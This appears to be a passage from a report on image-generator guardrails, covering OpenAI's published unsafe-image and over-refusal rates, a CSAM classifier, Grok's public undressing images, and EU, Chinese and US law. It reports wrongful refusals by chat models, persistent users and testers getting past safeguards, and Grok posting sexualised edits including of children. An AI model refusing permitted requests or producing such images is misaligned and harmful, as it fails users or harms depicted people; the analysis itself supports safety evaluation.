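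Thinking mode produced far fewer violations than standard mode, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn an unsafe request into a safe picture. But the checks missed a larger share of the violations that remained, probably because the training had removed the obvious ones and left the subtle ones. As a result, undetected violations made up nearly the same share of all pictures in both modes, at 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. A deployer who improves a generator's safety training should measure the guardrail's catch rate again, since it may have changed.

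### One unsafe picture per hundred prompts

The 2.5 card reports what a user would finally see for each test prompt, which is a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture. The last column below shows Sunburst's unsafe pictures as a share of its blocks and unsafe pictures combined, which estimates the share of violations that got through.

| Category | Unsafe pictures shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 | Sunburst's violations that got through |
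|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% | 21.9% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 0% |

Most of the safety in the first row comes from the generator. Sunburst drew a safe picture for 77% of the prompts, even though OpenAI had designed the prompts to cause violations. The guardrail's own miss rate is therefore closer to 5% than to 1%, and it could be higher if some of the blocked prompts would have produced safe pictures.

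The guardrail was much better at detecting sexual content than wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences. Nudity is visible, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram. Only 13% of the wrongdoing prompts led to a block or an unsafe picture, so the estimate for that category is based on few cases.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the 2.5 models and Images 2.0 in the share of unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category. The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% may therefore be due to chance. The 0% rate for extremism is weak evidence of safety, because the published percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 attempts, the true rate for such prompts could be as high as 7%.

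Figures from different cards aren't comparable either. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.9% of prompts in its own card and for 1.64% in the next card. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading, the safeguards or something else between the two tests.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users see an unsafe picture. OpenAI designed the prompts to elicit unsafe pictures, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But the figures can also miss unsafe pictures, because the grader is itself a model. If it and the safety reasoning model overlook the same kind of violation, the picture counts as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors.

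The test also doesn't show what a persistent user could achieve. If each of 100 different prompts had an independent 1.09% chance of success, the chance of at least one unsafe picture would be

1 − (1 − 0.0109)^100 ≈ 67%

Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal could do better. But a company can watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI reviews conversations afterward for signs of biological misuse and suspends some of the accounts involved.

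### What stricter blocking costs

The 2.0 and 2.5 cards give no rate of false blocks, although an earlier card did. That card was a March 2025 addendum to the system card for GPT-4o, a language model that had just gained the ability to generate images (OpenAI, 2025). It used two measures: "not unsafe", the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden image, and "not over-refused", the share in which it did not refuse an acceptable request.

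OpenAI reported both measures with and without refusals by the chat model, which come on top of the other safeguards.

| | Without chat refusals | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Not over-refused | 0.941 | 0.856 |

The extra layer cut the share of unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%. These figures are too old to describe the current system, and the newer cards have no equivalent measure. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether the company has solved this problem or has accepted more wrongful refusals in exchange for fewer unsafe pictures.

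Even a low rate of false blocks affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service generates a million pictures, 0.1% of them break the policy, and the guardrail catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

| | Violating pictures | Acceptable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
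| Released | 50 | 979,020 |

About 21 of every 22 blocked pictures would be acceptable. To have as many correct blocks as false ones, the service would need a false-block rate below 0.1%.

OpenAI's users create about 4 billion pictures a week, according to CIOL. At that scale, the same rates would mean 200,000 missed violations and 80 million false blocks every week. OpenAI's real rates may be far lower.

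How a deployer combines two checks also affects both kinds of error. The next table shows the results for the same million pictures if each check has the rates above and the two checks' errors are independent.

| Rule | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
| Two checks, and either can block | 998 | 2 | 39,560 |
| Two checks, and both must agree | 902 | 98 | 400 |

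OpenAI's system follows the second rule, since any stage can end a request, so extra layers tend to raise false blocks along with safety. The third rule suits a fast first check that passes doubtful pictures to a slower model or a person. That rule nearly doubles the missed violations in this example, so a deployer would need a more sensitive first check to compensate.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

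Human review is especially important for CSAM because a flag can lead to a report to the authorities. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for this material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and it offers the classifier free to vetted organisations. The classifier returns risk scores that help reviewers decide which pictures to examine first, and a separate signal for whether a picture may be AI-generated, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. That signal could help investigators decide where a child may need urgent help, although an AI-generated picture can also depict a real child.

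OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing system on pictures that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer pictures and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged picture was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first. If a system finds the same number of abusive pictures with 52% as many flags, its precision must rise by a factor of

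1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The improvement would save reviewers a lot of distressing work, but it doesn't reveal how many abusive pictures either system misses.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from three companies that also tested the classifier before its release. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

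These percentages measure different things. Fal's figure is the precision of its high-confidence flags, and precision would probably be lower for other flags. SafetyKit's figure is recall for one type of picture. The share of cases that lead to a ban depends on each company's rules as well as on the classifier, and none of the three figures is an overall miss rate.

Even so, publishing any results is unusual in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new material. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier covers its training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues regard this disclosure as real progress because other organisations need the information to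 use such a system well.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* gives some reasons for the earlier lack of disclosure. Thorn and Google supply most of the third-party classifiers that platforms have disclosed, and customers can't easily switch. Child sexual abuse images are also illegal to possess, so it is very hard for outside researchers to build a test set. A company's published figures may therefore be the only ones available.

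Errors also affect users directly. Newsroom America reports that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to find abusive material, it now removes the conversation, points the user towards help and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure and a report to the authorities. These penalties make it harder to keep trying prompts until one works, an effect that tests of single prompts can't measure. But a user flagged by mistake loses access to the account for a day, not just the requested picture.

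### Other companies and moving pictures

Google Cloud's documentation lists the categories its filters cover, including violence, sexual content and hate, as well as the celebrity and person filters. This list helps developers understand why a picture was blocked, but it doesn't include the filters' error rates.

*A Safety Report*, an outside test, found that 52% of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe on the T2ISafety benchmark, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both did badly with violence and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to rewrite risky prompts so that the pictures were milder, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream relied on blocking, and when its filters failed, it often produced highly toxic pictures. Rewriting therefore has an advantage when a later check fails.

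The 52% can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09% because the prompts and grading were different. No published test runs all of these products on the same prompts and also counts their false blocks, so they can't be ranked reliably.

Video needs more checks than a single picture. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 describes safety models that examined the frames of the finished video, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. A frame can reveal nudity, but a newsreader's false spoken claim appears only in the transcript. The description could help with events that no single frame shows. NewsGuard's test with false claims showed that these checks still had large gaps. OpenAI has since shut Sora down.

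Images 2.6 raises some of the same problems, because it can make animated GIFs. The model generates a sheet of sequential frames, which then play in a loop (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). If a guardrail checked 12 frames separately, with an independent 2% chance of a false block on each, it would wrongly block about 21.5% of harmless animations. The actual rate would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier would tend to make the same decision about them.

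Checking frames separately could also miss a violation. One frame might show a raised hand and the next a person on the floor, but only the sequence shows a blow. Users can edit individual frames in ChatGPT, so a guardrail would have to check the whole animation again after each edit.

### When the safeguards fail in public

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the resulting pictures in public replies. Some showed children. X first limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers. It later announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show those people in revealing clothes.

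Checking only the finished picture would have missed much of this. A picture of a woman in a bikini breaks few content policies and could be an ordinary holiday photograph. A guardrail can identify the violation by comparing the output with the uploaded photo, in which she was fully dressed, and checking the user's editing instruction. The combined analysis in OpenAI's 2.5 system is meant for this kind of request.

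The restrictions on Grok also show that a company can change a hosted service for all its users at once, without retraining the generator. X imposed them only after the pictures had spread, which suggests that the earlier failure came more from its policy than from any technical obstacle.

Company tests may also overstate how well safeguards stop determined users, since the UK's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every AI system it tested (IBTimes UK, 2026).

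### Legal duties and open models

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI-generated CSAM and intimate imagery of people who haven't consented. A company that offers a general image generator in the EU can hardly comply without some safeguard on prompts, outputs or both. If it has no record of who has consented, the simplest safeguard is to refuse all sexual or undressing edits of real people, though this would also block some lawful pictures.

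China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. This duty begins only once the image is online, so the act doesn't require an output guardrail.

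Laws aimed at companies have less effect on generators with open weights, which anyone can download and run. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine open image-editing models with a plain request to undress someone. Seven complied, so their users don't need a clever prompt or technical skill to get past a filter.

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out its output guardrail, but safeguards inside the model are harder to remove. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers to filter explicit material out of its training data, and a developer of an open model could do the same before release. Further training on new pictures can still restore what the filter removed.

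External checks on an open model's output therefore depend on who runs the model. A hosting company such as fal can check every picture it generates for its customers, and a social network can check what people upload. If someone generates a picture on their own computer and sends it privately, companies may never get to check it.
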